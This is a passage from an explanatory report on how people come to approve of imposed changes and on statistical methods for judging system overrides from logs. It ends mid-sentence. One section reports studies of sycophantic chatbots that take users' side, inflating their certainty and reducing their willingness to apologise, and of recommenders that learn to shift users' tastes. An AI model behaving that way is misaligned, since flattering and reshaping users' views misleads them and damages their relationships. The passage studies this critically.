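Nobody had driven under the new limits yet, so people could not have learned from experience what they were like, but they might have inferred that a law certain to pass must be sensible. To check, Laurin and colleagues told 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving, in either the United States or India, that was either certain or only likely to pass. People should be able to make the same inference about a certain ban in either country. But they attached less importance to using a phone at the wheel only when the ban was certain and would apply to them. When a ban in their own country was only likely, they attached more importance to using one.

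Approval rates can mislead evaluators who compare overrides. If one app lets users switch an override off and another doesn't, the first may get more complaints because its users can still hope for something else, even if its override is better. An evaluator who relies on approval rates would then favor the app that gave its users no way out.

Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, looked for the same process outside the laboratory, in the days around a change that everyone expected. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the sample sizes:

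| Change | Who answered | What differed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles (2014) | 29 residents the day before, 50 others the following week | More positive attitudes to the ban |
| Ontario's ban on smoking in parks and on patios (2015) | 127 smokers two days before, 121 others two days after | Smokers remembered having smoked less in those places |
| Donald Trump's inauguration (2017) | 621 Americans, twice before and once within three days after | People were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive as more negative |

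The San Francisco samples are tiny, and different people answered before and after. The Ontario study is more interesting because every smoker had already answered the same question in an earlier survey. Those who answered again before the ban gave much the same figure, while those who answered after it gave a lower estimate of how much they used to smoke in the places it covered. The ban can't have changed how much they smoked before it, so they may have been playing down what they had lost, or may just have been reluctant to admit to something now illegal. Either way, if a company waits until after an override to ask users how much they used to value a feature, it shouldn't trust the answer.

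In the third study, attitudes improved even among people who disliked Trump's performance at the inauguration. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing*, they also improved whether or not people reported having recently learned something that changed their opinion. Laurin takes this as evidence of rationalisation, but people are poor at noticing what has changed their minds, so the evidence is less decisive than it sounds. The study also had no group for whom the inauguration didn't happen, so favourable news coverage that week could account for some of the rise. "Nearly twice as likely" describes the direction of the changes, not their size.

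People don't always come to approve of an outcome imposed on them. PsyPost's *Cognitive dissonance might help explain why Republicans lost faith* (2022) reports that Republicans became less likely to see the 2020 election as legitimate as Joe Biden's victory became clearer. Rejecting an unwelcome result, like approving of it, relieves the discomfort it causes. Perhaps the legal challenges made the result seem unsettled, as the pending vote did in the speed-limit experiment, but that is a guess.

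### The Stockholm congestion charge

In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers to cross into or out of the inner city, despite public opposition and the mayor's earlier promise not to. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) brings together six surveys of residents' views. The table leaves out those who didn't know how they would vote.

| Survey | State of the charge | Would vote for it |
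|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Planned | 43% |
| 2005 | About to start | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | Permanent for four months | 65% |
| 2010 | In force | 67% |
| 2011 | In force | 68% |

Support for the charge rose while residents' beliefs about its effect on congestion barely changed, which suggests that people didn't come to approve of it mainly because they saw it work. Traffic into and out of the inner city did fall by about 22%, and queues shrank noticeably. Beliefs about the effect became a little more favourable in 2006, but by 2010 they had fallen back to roughly where they were in 2004, while support stayed high. Support also rose among people who thought the charge did nothing, more than tripling from its lowest point. Among drivers who often paid, it rose from 15% to 53%.

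The rise in support among people who saw no effect is less striking because the group isn't made up of the same people each year. If some supporters stopped believing that the charge reduced congestion, they would join this group and raise its support without changing their minds about the charge. Such moves between groups can't explain why support rose overall.

People could also have learned something that the surveys didn't ask about. Before the trial, many feared crowded trains, jammed ring roads and disruption to their daily lives, but these problems mostly didn't occur. Eliasson accepts that this may have helped, but doubts that it explains a similar rise in support among people without cars. He favours the explanation that the charge became less of a moral issue. People first saw it as an attack on motorists and the product of a broken promise. After a referendum, and a deal between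 the parties to spend the revenue on a new road, they came to see it as routine traffic management. The share of press articles that were favourable also rose during the trial, from 3% to 42%.

Eliasson had earlier attributed more of the support to actual traffic effects. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) concludes that strong public support depended on the charge's real and perceived effects on traffic, along with people's environmental and political attitudes. The two papers are at least partly compatible, since beliefs can explain who supports the charge in a given year without explaining why support grows.

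The city switched the charge off before the referendum of September 2006, and 53% of voters still chose to bring it back. This counts against the idea that residents approved of the charge only because it was in place and they couldn't avoid it, since support should then have dropped once it was gone. But it had been gone only briefly, and many may have expected it to return.

Residents were bad at remembering that they had changed their minds. Between 2005 and 2006, the share of all respondents intending to vote yes rose by 19 percentage points, and in 2006, 29% of respondents were yes-voters who said they had become more positive that year. In a 2007 survey about the same period, only 13% said so. A company that asks users whether an override changed their minds, or relies on them to recall what they wanted before it, will therefore miss much of the change.

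People do not always come to approve of a policy as they get used to it. In 2013, Gothenburg introduced a congestion charge similar to Stockholm's. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support was declining in Gothenburg while it was still growing in Stockholm. Support fell slightly after both cities revised their systems, according to *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*.

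### Telling learning from rationalisation

The clearest test of whether people are rationalising a change is whether they warm to it before it takes effect. Suppose YouTube tells a subscriber on Monday that her lock-screen alerts will stop on Friday. If her opinion of the change improves by half a point before Friday, that is evidence of rationalisation, because she hasn't yet experienced a quieter phone. If it improves by another half-point over the next month, she may have discovered that she likes the quiet, or she may have continued to talk herself into it.

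Comparing people can help show whether later approval comes from learning or rationalisation. If subscribers are learning from experience, those who were getting thirty alerts a day should warm to the change more than those who were getting one. But Laurin and colleagues found that rationalisation is also stronger among people with more at stake, so this comparison alone can't distinguish the two. A company could run a better test by giving some people a good replacement for what they chose and others a poor one. Learning should raise approval of the good replacement and lower approval of the poor one. If people warm to both equally, they are probably rationalising.

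Many people will come to approve for more than one reason. A Stockholm driver may have noticed the emptier streets, found the congestion charge less of a nuisance than she feared, and decided that resenting it was pointless.

### Chatbots that persuade users they are right

Sycophantic chatbots, though they don't override anyone's choices, show how a system can earn approval by changing how people see their own situation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a chatbot's response to it. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a live chatbot. Whether the chatbot took their side was decided at random.

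After the live conversations, people whose chatbot had sided with them rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated the sycophantic chatbot's responses as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues measured only intentions, so it is unclear how many friendships suffered. Some participants may have been in the right, which would have made an apology a mistake. But participants were split at random, so the gap between the groups came from the chatbot and not from who was in the right.

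Like the Claude users who took on false beliefs, these people were rating a chatbot using a judgement the chatbot had given them. Asking them again a month later wouldn't correct this unless something had changed their minds in the meantime, such as hearing the other person's side of the story.

Rathje and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with politics. In the three experiments in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, with 3,285 people, brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and made them more certain of those views. Participants enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more and considered them unbiased, but saw chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased. Users may therefore be least suspicious of influence that pushes them the way they already lean. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people grew less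 satisfied with their real-world interactions, which suggests that such effects can go beyond a single conversation.

### Recommenders and lasting changes in taste

For recommender systems, much of the early evidence came from simulations. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes changed in response to what they saw. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement learned to shift those tastes. The researchers then trained a model on past interactions to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change preferences, and penalised changes that differed too much from how preferences would have shifted without interference. The penalised recommender avoided the manipulation and still produced engagement. Because the researchers had programmed the users to be malleable,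 the simulation shows what a recommender could learn to do to such people, but not whether real people are like that.

Field experiments have since had more mixed results. For three months around the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced some consenting Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't change significantly.

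A feed algorithm may have influenced users' attitudes even if those attitudes don't change when it is switched off. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Trump. Moving from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. This seems to be partly because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

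Opinions about current affairs changed but party loyalties didn't, so the study isn't evidence that a feed can fundamentally change a person. But it does mean that an experiment can find no change from removing an established system even though the system changed people when it was introduced. Similarly, a subscriber might ignore restored alerts because she had filled her feed with other channels while the alerts were off.

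## Estimating the effect of overrides from logged decisions

Off-policy evaluation uses a company's existing records of which choices its system overrode or honoured, and how users responded, to estimate how users would have fared under a different rule. It is quicker than running a new experiment, but it requires the system to have sometimes overridden and sometimes honoured the same kind of choice. A system with high confidence in its overrides may never have honoured the choices in question.

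### What a log has to contain

For each decision, the log must include the situation c (everything that influenced the decision), the action a, the propensity p with which the system took that action, and the outcome y. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang, Shi and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) starts from a log of this form. Companies often don't record the propensity and can only estimate it afterwards.

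The logging policy is the rule that produced the logged decisions, and the target policy is the rule to be evaluated. Testing a welfare claim requires comparing two target policies, one that overrides the user at every disagreement and one that always honours her choice. The difference between their average outcomes is the effect of overriding on the users who are overridden, so the log must include the disagreements in which the user got her way.

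### Weighting by the inverse of the propensity

Suppose a video app sometimes plays something calmer than the video a user picked, and later asks whether she endorses what it did. An invented log contains 1,000 cases in which the app and the user disagreed about what to play. Half occurred late at night, when the app overrode the user with probability 0.8, and half during the day, when it did so with probability 0.2.

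| | Overridden | Endorse it later | Honoured | Endorse it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late night | 400 sessions | 70% | 100 sessions | 75% |
| Daytime | 100 sessions | 30% | 400 sessions | 40% |
| All | 500 sessions | 62% | 500 sessions | 47% |

Overriding does worse both at night and by day, yet it looks 15 points better in the bottom row. This is Simpson's paradox. Most overrides happen at night, when users endorse more of what happens whether or not the app overrides them.

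Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this by giving more weight to sessions in which the app did something it rarely did at that time of day. The app overrode daytime choices with probability 0.2, so each overridden daytime session counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. It overrode night-time choices with probability 0.8, so each of those sessions counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. The 280 endorsements at night (70% of 400) then count as 350, and the 30 by day count as 150. Dividing their sum by the 1,000 sessions gives an estimated endorsement rate of 0.50 for always overriding. The weights are reversed for always honouring, so the 75 endorsements at night count as 375 and the 160 by day count as 200. That gives a rate of 0.575, which is 7.5 percentage points higher than for always overriding.

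To see why this works, take any situation in which the system overrides with probability p. Out of N such sessions, about pN will be overridden. If each counts 1/p times, together they count as N sessions, so they stand in for the whole group. In symbols, with A = 1 for an override and A = 0 otherwise:

E[(A/p) × Y] = p × (1/p) × E[Y(1)] + (1 − p) × 0 = E[Y(1)]

The calculation assumes that p is above zero and that, among sessions in the same recorded situation, the system picks at random which ones to override.

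For any target policy π, the weight is the probability that π would take the logged action, divided by the probability with which the system took it:

w_i = π(a_i | c_i) / p_i

estimate = (1/n) Σ w_i y_i

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011), by Miroslav Dudík, John Langford and Lihong Li, traces the method to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. *Unifying On- and Off-Policy Variance Reduction Methods* (2026) shows that an ordinary A/B test is a special case of the method, in which everyone has the same known chance of getting each version.

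*Learning to Call* (2025) gives a small real example. A maternal health programme made 25,109 automated calls, each in one of seven time slots picked at random. The researchers used these calls to estimate whether more would have been answered if the programme had called each person in the slot where she had previously answered most often. They gave calls that happened to fall in that slot a weight of 7 and all others a weight of 0. The estimated answer rate was 43.6%, slightly below the 44.8% for random calling. The researchers learned, without trying the rule on anyone, that it needed more data about each person.

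Weighting doesn't remove preference shaping, so the 0.50 may include some, just as an experiment's result would.

### Reducing the noise

Large weights make the estimate noisy, because a few answers can change it a lot. A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For the 500 overridden sessions it is 1,000² / 3,125 = 320, so they are about as informative as 320 equally weighted sessions. If the app had overridden only 1% of daytime choices, each overridden daytime session would have a weight of 100.

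The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions:

estimate = Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i

Suppose that by chance the app overrode 120 daytime sessions instead of 100. The ordinary estimate for always overriding rises from 0.50 to 0.53, because the overridden sessions now count as 1,100 sessions instead of 1,000. The self-normalised estimate divides by 1,100 and gives 0.48, which is closer to 0.50. If every user had endorsed the override, the ordinary estimate would have been an impossible 110%, and the self-normalised estimate would have been 100%.

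The self-normalised estimator is slightly biased, but the bias disappears as the log grows, and the estimates can be much less noisy. For rankings of 14 items, *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) found that self-normalising one estimator raised its squared bias from 1.0 to 4.0 but cut its variance from 314 to 6.5. However, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) reports simulations in which self-normalising made little difference or slightly increased the error.

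Another approach, the direct method, trains a model to predict the outcome m(c, a) of each action in each situation, then averages the predictions for whatever the target policy would do. It avoids large weights but inherits every error in the model. The doubly robust estimator starts from the same predictions and uses weighting to correct them:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [m(c_i, π) + w_i (y_i − m(c_i, a_i))]

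Here m(c_i, π) is the prediction for the action the target policy would take. Suppose the app's model ignores the time of day and predicts 0.62 for every override, so the direct method gives 0.62. At night the prediction is 0.08 too low, and by day it is 0.32 too high. The weighted correction is (400 × 1.25 × 0.08 − 100 × 5 × 0.32) / 1,000 = −0.12, which brings the estimate back to 0.50.

The estimate is also 0.50 if the model correctly predicts 0.70 and 0.30 but the analyst wrongly sets every propensity to 0.5. The prediction errors then average zero both at night and by day, so the correction is zero. The estimate is therefore unbiased if either the model or the propensities are right. A good model also reduces the noise, because the weights then multiply small errors instead of whole outcomes.

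The direct method can look more reliable than it is. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, tested it on about 10,000 recommendations from a Japanese fashion site, for which they knew the new policy's true click rate, 0.420%. The direct method gave the narrowest 95% interval, 0.438% to 0.474%, but it excluded the true rate. The weighted estimators' intervals included the true rate but were about 0.8 percentage points wide, nearly twice the click rate itself.

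To compare two policies, it helps to estimate the difference between them directly. In *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, Jeunen (2026) gives each session the weight (π(a | c) − π′(a | c)) / p, where π and π′ are the two policies. If both policies would certainly have chosen the same action, the weight is zero, so the session adds no noise. Jeunen proves that in an A/B test this estimate is never noisier than the usual comparison of averages, once the analyst subtracts a suitable constant from every outcome. For overrides, this amounts to leaving out the sessions in which the system and the user agreed.

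### Ranked lists and large sets of actions

A feed usually has many more than two actions to choose from. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to pick and order 10 videos out of 100, so the probability of any one list is tiny and the weights become enormous. Researchers usually make simplifying assumptions about how people read a list, or group similar actions and weight by the probability of the group. Wang and colleagues use groups to estimate results for items the old system never showed, based on similar items it did show. The estimate will be biased to the extent that the items in a group differ.

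A company can often avoid this difficulty. If it only wants to know whether its existing overrides help, it has just two actions to compare, overriding and honouring the user's choice, however many videos it could have played. If it wants to evaluate a new way of choosing the replacement video, it has to deal with the large set of actions again.

### When the system always overrides

Inverse propensity scoring needs overlap, meaning that the system had some chance of taking each action in every situation. But according to *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025), most industrial systems are deterministic by default. A system that always acts on its best prediction will override every late-night choice it classifies as a mistake. The propensity of honouring those choices is then zero, so their weight (1/0) is undefined, and the log contains no sessions in which they were honoured.

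Standard software may still produce an estimate. As Wang and colleagues show, inverse propensity scoring in effect counts the outcome of every missing action as zero. If the video app had overridden all 500 night-time choices, always overriding would still score 0.50, but always honouring would score 0.20 because its estimate would include no endorsements from the night. Overriding would appear to be 30 points better when it is really 7.5 points worse. Self-normalising gives 0.40 for honouring, which is the daytime rate alone, so overriding still appears better. The doubly robust estimator uses a model's prediction for honoured nights, which can't be checked against the log.

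Without further assumptions, the log can only provide bounds. Night-time endorsement is 0.70 when the app overrides. If it honoured the choices, endorsement could be anywhere from 0 to 1. So:

0.70 − 1 ≤ effect at night ≤ 0.70 − 0

The effect lies between −0.30 and +0.70. A hundred times as much data would make the 0.70 more precise but would leave the range 1.00 wide. If the app still overrides at random during the day, the daytime effect is known to be −0.10, and the average over all 1,000 sessions lies between −0.20 and +0.30. The width of that range, 0.50, equals the share of sessions without overlap.

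*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) narrows such bounds by assuming that similar situations have similar outcomes. Suppose the app overrides a choice whenever it is more than 90% confident that the choice is a mistake, and honours it otherwise. Just below the cut-off, users endorse 60% of honoured choices. If that rate can change by at most 2 points for each extra point of confidence, users would endorse between 50% and 70% of their choices if the app honoured them when it was 95% confident. If they endorse 70% of overrides at that level, the effect there is between 0 and +20 points. But the log can't be used to check how fast the rate changes above the cut-off, because the app honours no choices there. A company that believes its system detects mistakes should expect the rate to fall above the cut-off, while a sceptic will expect it to stay the same.

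*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) finds that existing estimators fail badly on deterministic logs, and instead uses the randomness in users' clicks. This is unlikely to help when an override keeps the video the user chose off the screen.

### What a small random share costs

The remedy is to honour a small random share of the choices the system would otherwise override. If the video app does this for 5% of them at night, it will honour the user's choice in about 500 of 10,000 disagreements. If endorsement is 0.75 among those and 0.70 among the 9,500 overridden, the estimated effect of overriding is −0.05, with a 95% interval from about −0.09 to −0.01. This gives the company a fairly clear answer, whereas its earlier range covered almost anything.

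Honouring only 5% of choices makes the estimate less precise. An even split would have given an interval less than half as wide, and the 5% share would need about five times as many sessions to match it. If overriding raised endorsement by 10 points, honouring 500 choices would lose about 50 endorsements. If overriding is harmful, those 500 users are better off because their choices were honoured.

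Many companies confine the randomness to a small group. Wang and colleagues describe running a separate randomised policy to collect data while most users get the ordinary system. Adyen, a payments company, had a deterministic main system but reserved some traffic for exploration, and Egg used the known probabilities in that traffic. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to choose the probabilities to make later estimates as accurate as possible, and notes that a company also wants users to have a good experience in the meantime.

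Some systems already randomise, but not where an evaluator of overrides most needs it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a policy for sending notifications in which the probability depends on the predicted values of sending and dropping each one:

Pr(send) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(value of sending − value of dropping)))

If an app used such a rule for overrides and the predicted values differed by 5, it would override with probability 0.993. Each honoured choice would then have a weight of about 149. The log would contain the least information about the cases where the app was most likely to override, so the company should set a minimum probability of honouring the user's choice. A minimum of 5% keeps these weights at or below 20.

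### Causes that the log leaves out

If the company didn't record propensities, or if people made some of the decisions, an analyst has to estimate the propensities from the recorded situations. The estimated effect can then be confounded by anything the log leaves out. Suppose moderators considered the time of day when deciding which videos to replace, but the log doesn't record the time. The analyst sees 500 overrides in 1,000 sessions and sets every propensity to 0.5. Weighting then gives 0.62 against 0.47, the same misleading comparison as without weighting.

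Gilotte, Aouali and colleagues (2025), researchers at the advertising company Criteo, tested the effect of missing variables in *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification*. They removed some information about users from a model that chose the layout of banner adverts. A direct prediction model trained on the remaining information lost 5–8% of clicks in a live test. Their new method, which used the logged propensities and the same reduced information, lost only 1–2%. They conclude that most of the direct model's loss came from confounding, not from having less information to act on.

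Sensitivity analysis measures how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to change the conclusion. One version, which *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) attributes to Tan (2006), assumes that the true odds of an override in any session are between 1/Λ and Λ (lambda) times the odds the analyst estimated. If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding.

For the log without the time of day, an estimated propensity of 0.5 means odds of 1. The analyst can then look for the weights least favourable to overriding. Of the 500 overridden users, 310 endorsed the override and 190 did not. Of the 500 whose choice was honoured, 235 endorsed and 265 did not. The least favourable weights count unhappy overridden users and happy honoured ones Λ times as much as the others:

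lowest score for overriding = 310 / (310 + 190Λ)

highest score for honouring = 235Λ / (235Λ + 265)

The two are equal, at about 0.55, when Λ is about 1.36. The apparent 15-point advantage could vanish if the true propensities ranged from 0.42 to 0.58 instead of all being 0.5. In this example the time of day changed the odds by a factor of 4, so the advantage was not reliable. With Λ set to 4, the effect could be anywhere from −0.49 to +0.69, a range that includes the true effect of −0.075 but rules out little.

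Λ is hard to choose because the strength of an unrecorded cause can't be estimated from the log. A company could start by checking how much its most important recorded variable shifts the odds, then consider whether anything unrecorded might matter as much. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* suggests calibrating Λ against credible bounds from another method, and in one application uses bounds derived from a randomised part of a study. But a company that can randomise even a small share of its overrides would do better to estimate the effect directly from that share.

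### How well offline estimates match live tests

Among the most encouraging results are those from Adyen, whose system adjusts the details of payment requests to make banks more likely to approve them. Over a year of A/B tests, Egg compared each test's live result with an estimate from logs. The weekly correlation between the two stayed above 0.8 for inverse propensity scoring and its self-normalised version, but was around zero for the doubly robust estimator and negative for the direct method. The doubly robust result is puzzling because, with correct propensities, a bad model should make the estimate noisier but not biased. Egg suspects the prediction model and says this needs further investigation.

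Adyen had unusually favourable conditions. It had the roughly one million transactions needed before most of the noise disappeared, and its outcome was clear because a payment either goes through or it doesn't. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the estimates got the size of each improvement right. Egg recommends using the estimates to decide which changes deserve a live test. A bad change that looks good offline will probably fail that test, but a good change that looks bad offline may never be tested.

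Criteo's figures, from Gilotte and colleagues, do show the sizes. They are changes in clicks relative to the banner model in use:

| Model tested | Estimate from logs | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction, less information | −6% | −8% to −5% |
| New method, less information | −1% | −2% to −1% |
| New method, full information | +1.5% | +0.4% to +0.5% |
| Direct prediction, a quarter of the users' data | −0.5% | −0.5% to −0.3% |
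| New method, a quarter of the users' data | +0.4% | 0% to +0.2% |

The estimates were in the right direction and fairly accurate for losses, but they overstated both gains, one of them about threefold. Criteo also trained a policy to maximise the inverse propensity estimate itself. The policy looked clearly better on data held back from training but didn't deliver the expected gain in the live test. Gilotte and colleagues suspect that each banner slightly affected how people responded to later ones. Whatever the cause, a company should expect an override it picked for its high offline score to do less well in live use.

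At Meta, the offline estimates were little use for picking a winner. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, had live click rates for six advertising policies, the existing one and five candidates. The company hadn't logged propensities, because auctions, filters and business rules all affect which advert appears, so the researchers used a classifier to estimate the weights. They repeated the analysis on 50 random subsamples of the data:

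| Estimator | Picked the best of five candidates | Average error in click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20% | – |
| Inverse propensity scoring | 24% | 4.1% |
| Direct method | 36% | 14.1% |
| Doubly robust | 38% | 1.9% |
| Doubly robust, with a model trained for the candidates | 44% | 2.0% |

An error of 2% is small, but it is much larger than the gap of about 0.15% that seemed to separate the top two candidates. Malmir and colleagues conclude that the company should send these candidates to a live test. They also propose a general rule for doing so, based on the share of a policy's actions that the log barely covers. For outcomes scored from 0 to 1, and with plenty of data, the loss from picking the wrong policy is at most about twice the largest such share among the candidates. If an app always overrides a certain choice, and that choice comes up in 5% of sessions, the log has no examples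 of the choice being honoured. Picking the wrong policy could then lower the average outcome by up to about 0.1.

The doubly robust estimators did best at Meta and poorly at Adyen, so a company can't choose an estimator from someone else's results and has to check its estimates against its own live tests. But a live test may run on data shaped by the existing system, so its result can differ substantially from what happens after a full launch, as Zheng and Zhao (2025) of the games company Roblox point out in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*.

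These companies checked estimates of clicks and payments, which they can record for nearly every decision. Data on endorsement is much scarcer, because most users don't answer surveys. If 4% of users replied, the 500 night-time choices that the video app honoured at random would yield 20 answers. Even if those 20 people were typical, the margin of error on their endorsement rate would be about 19 percentage points.

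## Logged data when effects are slow or the system is an AI assistant

The estimates from logs so far treat each override as independent of earlier ones. But if YouTube withholds ten alerts from a subscriber, she may lose interest in the channel and no longer mind missing the eleventh. An analyst who looks only at what happens after the eleventh decision will conclude that overriding her is harmless, and will miss the effect of the first ten.

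### Why the weights explode

Inverse propensity scoring can evaluate a whole sequence of T decisions, but the weight for the sequence is the product of the weights for the single decisions:

w = [π(a_1 | c_1) / p_1] × [π(a_2 | c_2) / p_2] × … × [π(a_T | c_T) / p_T]

Suppose an app flips a coin every day for 30 days to decide whether to override a user. To estimate how people would fare if the app honoured every choice, the analyst can use only the users it never overrode. Each of them has a weight of 2^30, or about a billion. A log of 100 million users has only about a 9% chance of containing even one.

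Honouring a random 5% of choices worked for single decisions, but it makes this problem worse. Over 30 choices, the app would override every choice for about 21% of users and honour every choice for only about one user in 10^39. If the company instead picks 5% of users at random and honours all their choices for the month, each of those users has a weight of just 20. This design is called a holdout, and the company has to set it up in advance.

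An analyst who has only an ordinary log can shrink the weights by making an assumption:

| Remedy | Effect on the weights | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each day's outcome only by the decisions up to that day | 32 on day 5, but still a billion on day 30 | Later decisions can't affect earlier outcomes |
| Count only the last three decisions | At most 8 | Older overrides no longer matter |
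| Compare how often each policy leads users into each recorded state | Usually much smaller, since many sequences lead to the same state | The recorded state includes everything about the past that affects the future |
| Model how users respond, then simulate the policy | No weights | The model is right about how users change |

Later decisions can't affect earlier outcomes, so they can be left out of those outcomes' weights, but slow effects appear late in the month, when the weights are largest. Counting only recent decisions assumes there are no slow effects. Weighting by states is more promising, but the recorded state would have to include the subscriber's interest in the channel, and the log contains only her clicks.

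*Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) proposes running the new policy for a short time and combining the results with full-length records from an older policy. This requires a way to predict later results from early ones.

### Predicting a late outcome from early signs

A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of a later outcome. In *The surrogate index* (2019), Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues combine several surrogates into one prediction of the later outcome. The analyst learns from historical data how the surrogates predict that outcome, then uses this relationship to predict it from the early results of a short experiment.

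In an invented example, past records show that 80% of users who were satisfied in week two were doing well a year later, compared with 40% of those who were dissatisfied. In a two-week experiment, 70% of overridden users are satisfied, compared with 50% of users whose choices the company honoured. The predicted share doing well after a year is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68% for the overridden group and 60% for the other. After only two weeks, then, the override seems to raise the share of users who will be doing well in a year by 8 percentage points.

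The calculation needs two conditions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means the override affects the late outcome only through the early measurements, so two similar users who are equally satisfied in week two have the same expected late outcome whether or not the company overrode their choices. Comparability means the link between early and late results is the same in the historical data as in the experiment. It could fail if, for instance, people's tastes change with the seasons.

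Satisfaction is no longer a valid surrogate for the long-term outcome if the override changes what users want. The company estimated the 80% from users who were satisfied because they were getting what they wanted, but some overridden users may be satisfied because they have stopped caring about what they lost. If only 65% of the satisfied overridden users are doing well after a year, then 57.5% of the whole overridden group are doing well, and the override has lowered that share by 2.5 points.

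More early measurements can help. If the company also asks users in week two how much they still care about the channel, it can separate satisfied users who got what they wanted from those who gave up wanting it. But it still needs data on past users who went through a similar change to learn how such users fare later.

If the late outcome is a survey answer, even an accurate prediction may only foresee approval by a standard that the override has changed.

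*Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (2024) points to earlier work on frequent health nudges, which may make people more active for a while but later make them less active or drive them out of the programme. Overrides are often just as persistent. If a system overrides a user's choices for a year, a measurement in week two can reflect only the first two weeks of overrides.

### Relaxing the surrogate condition

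Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, split the expected late outcome into a part that the early measurements explain and a remainder that also depends on the action:

q(x, a, s) = g(x, s) + h(x, a, s)

Here x describes the user, a is the action, and s is the set of early measurements, no longer a standard of judgement. The surrogate method assumes h is zero. Saito and colleagues estimate h with a model and handle g by weighting. Their weights are based on how likely each policy is to produce the early result, instead of how likely it is to take the action.

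These weights can be much smaller than ordinary ones. Suppose the old policy in the example overrode 20% of choices and a new one would override 80%. The ordinary weights are 4 for an overridden user and 0.25 for the rest. In week two, 54% of users are satisfied under the old policy and 66% would be under the new one. These weights are therefore 66/54 = 1.22 for a satisfied user and 34/46 = 0.74 for a dissatisfied one.

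The estimate is unbiased if surrogacy holds, or if the model gets the difference between actions right for users with the same early result. In the example, the model would have to get the 15-point gap right between satisfied users whose choices the company honoured (80%) and satisfied users it overrode (65%), though it could be wrong about both rates by the same amount. To learn that gap, the company needs a full year of records for both groups, which it won't have for a new kind of override. The method also evaluates one decision at a time, so it doesn't solve the problem of thirty decisions in a row.

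Saito and colleagues tested it on a music streaming service, where about four million users got one of three recommendation policies for three weeks in 2023. They predicted streams in week three from history and from results in week one:

| Method | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity scoring | 8.47 | 9.74 | 6.61 |
| Surrogates alone | 8.32 | 9.57 | 6.48 |
| Doubly robust | 8.05 | 9.41 | 6.34 |
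| New method | 7.00 | 8.62 | 5.72 |

The figures are mean squared errors in thousandths. The new method's error is 8% to 13% below that of the doubly robust estimator, a modest improvement. The paper reports 9.2% to 15.0% because it divides by the smaller error. Three weeks is also short compared with the year it took for the results of Facebook's notification test to reverse, and streams measure use rather than welfare.

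### Learning from logs, then testing live

Twitter's notification system is an example of what a company can do with a poor log and a live test. The data problem is the same as with overrides, although withholding an alert wasn't an override because users hadn't asked for each particular one. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that a system that optimizes only for the next response will always send an alert, because users can't open one they don't receive. The harm comes later, when people learn to ignore alerts or turn them off.

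The log came from deterministic rules and didn't record unsent notifications, so weighting was impossible. O'Brien and colleagues instead modelled how a user's chance of opening an alert varied with her streak, the number of alerts in a row she had just opened or ignored. People who had ignored several were less likely than usual to open the next one. Some of that is probably coincidence, since someone who ignores alerts on weekdays and opens them at weekends will also have streaks. The researchers therefore guessed the share κ (kappa) of the pattern that was causal:

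adjusted factor = 1 + κ × (observed factor − 1)

For example, if people on a losing streak open alerts half as often as usual, the observed factor is 0.5. With κ at 0.2, the model assumes that the streak itself lowers the chance by only 10%. From this model they calculated, for each type of user and each streak, how likely an alert had to be to get opened before it was worth sending. They then tried several values of κ in a 33-day live test. The results are changes relative to Twitter's existing rule:

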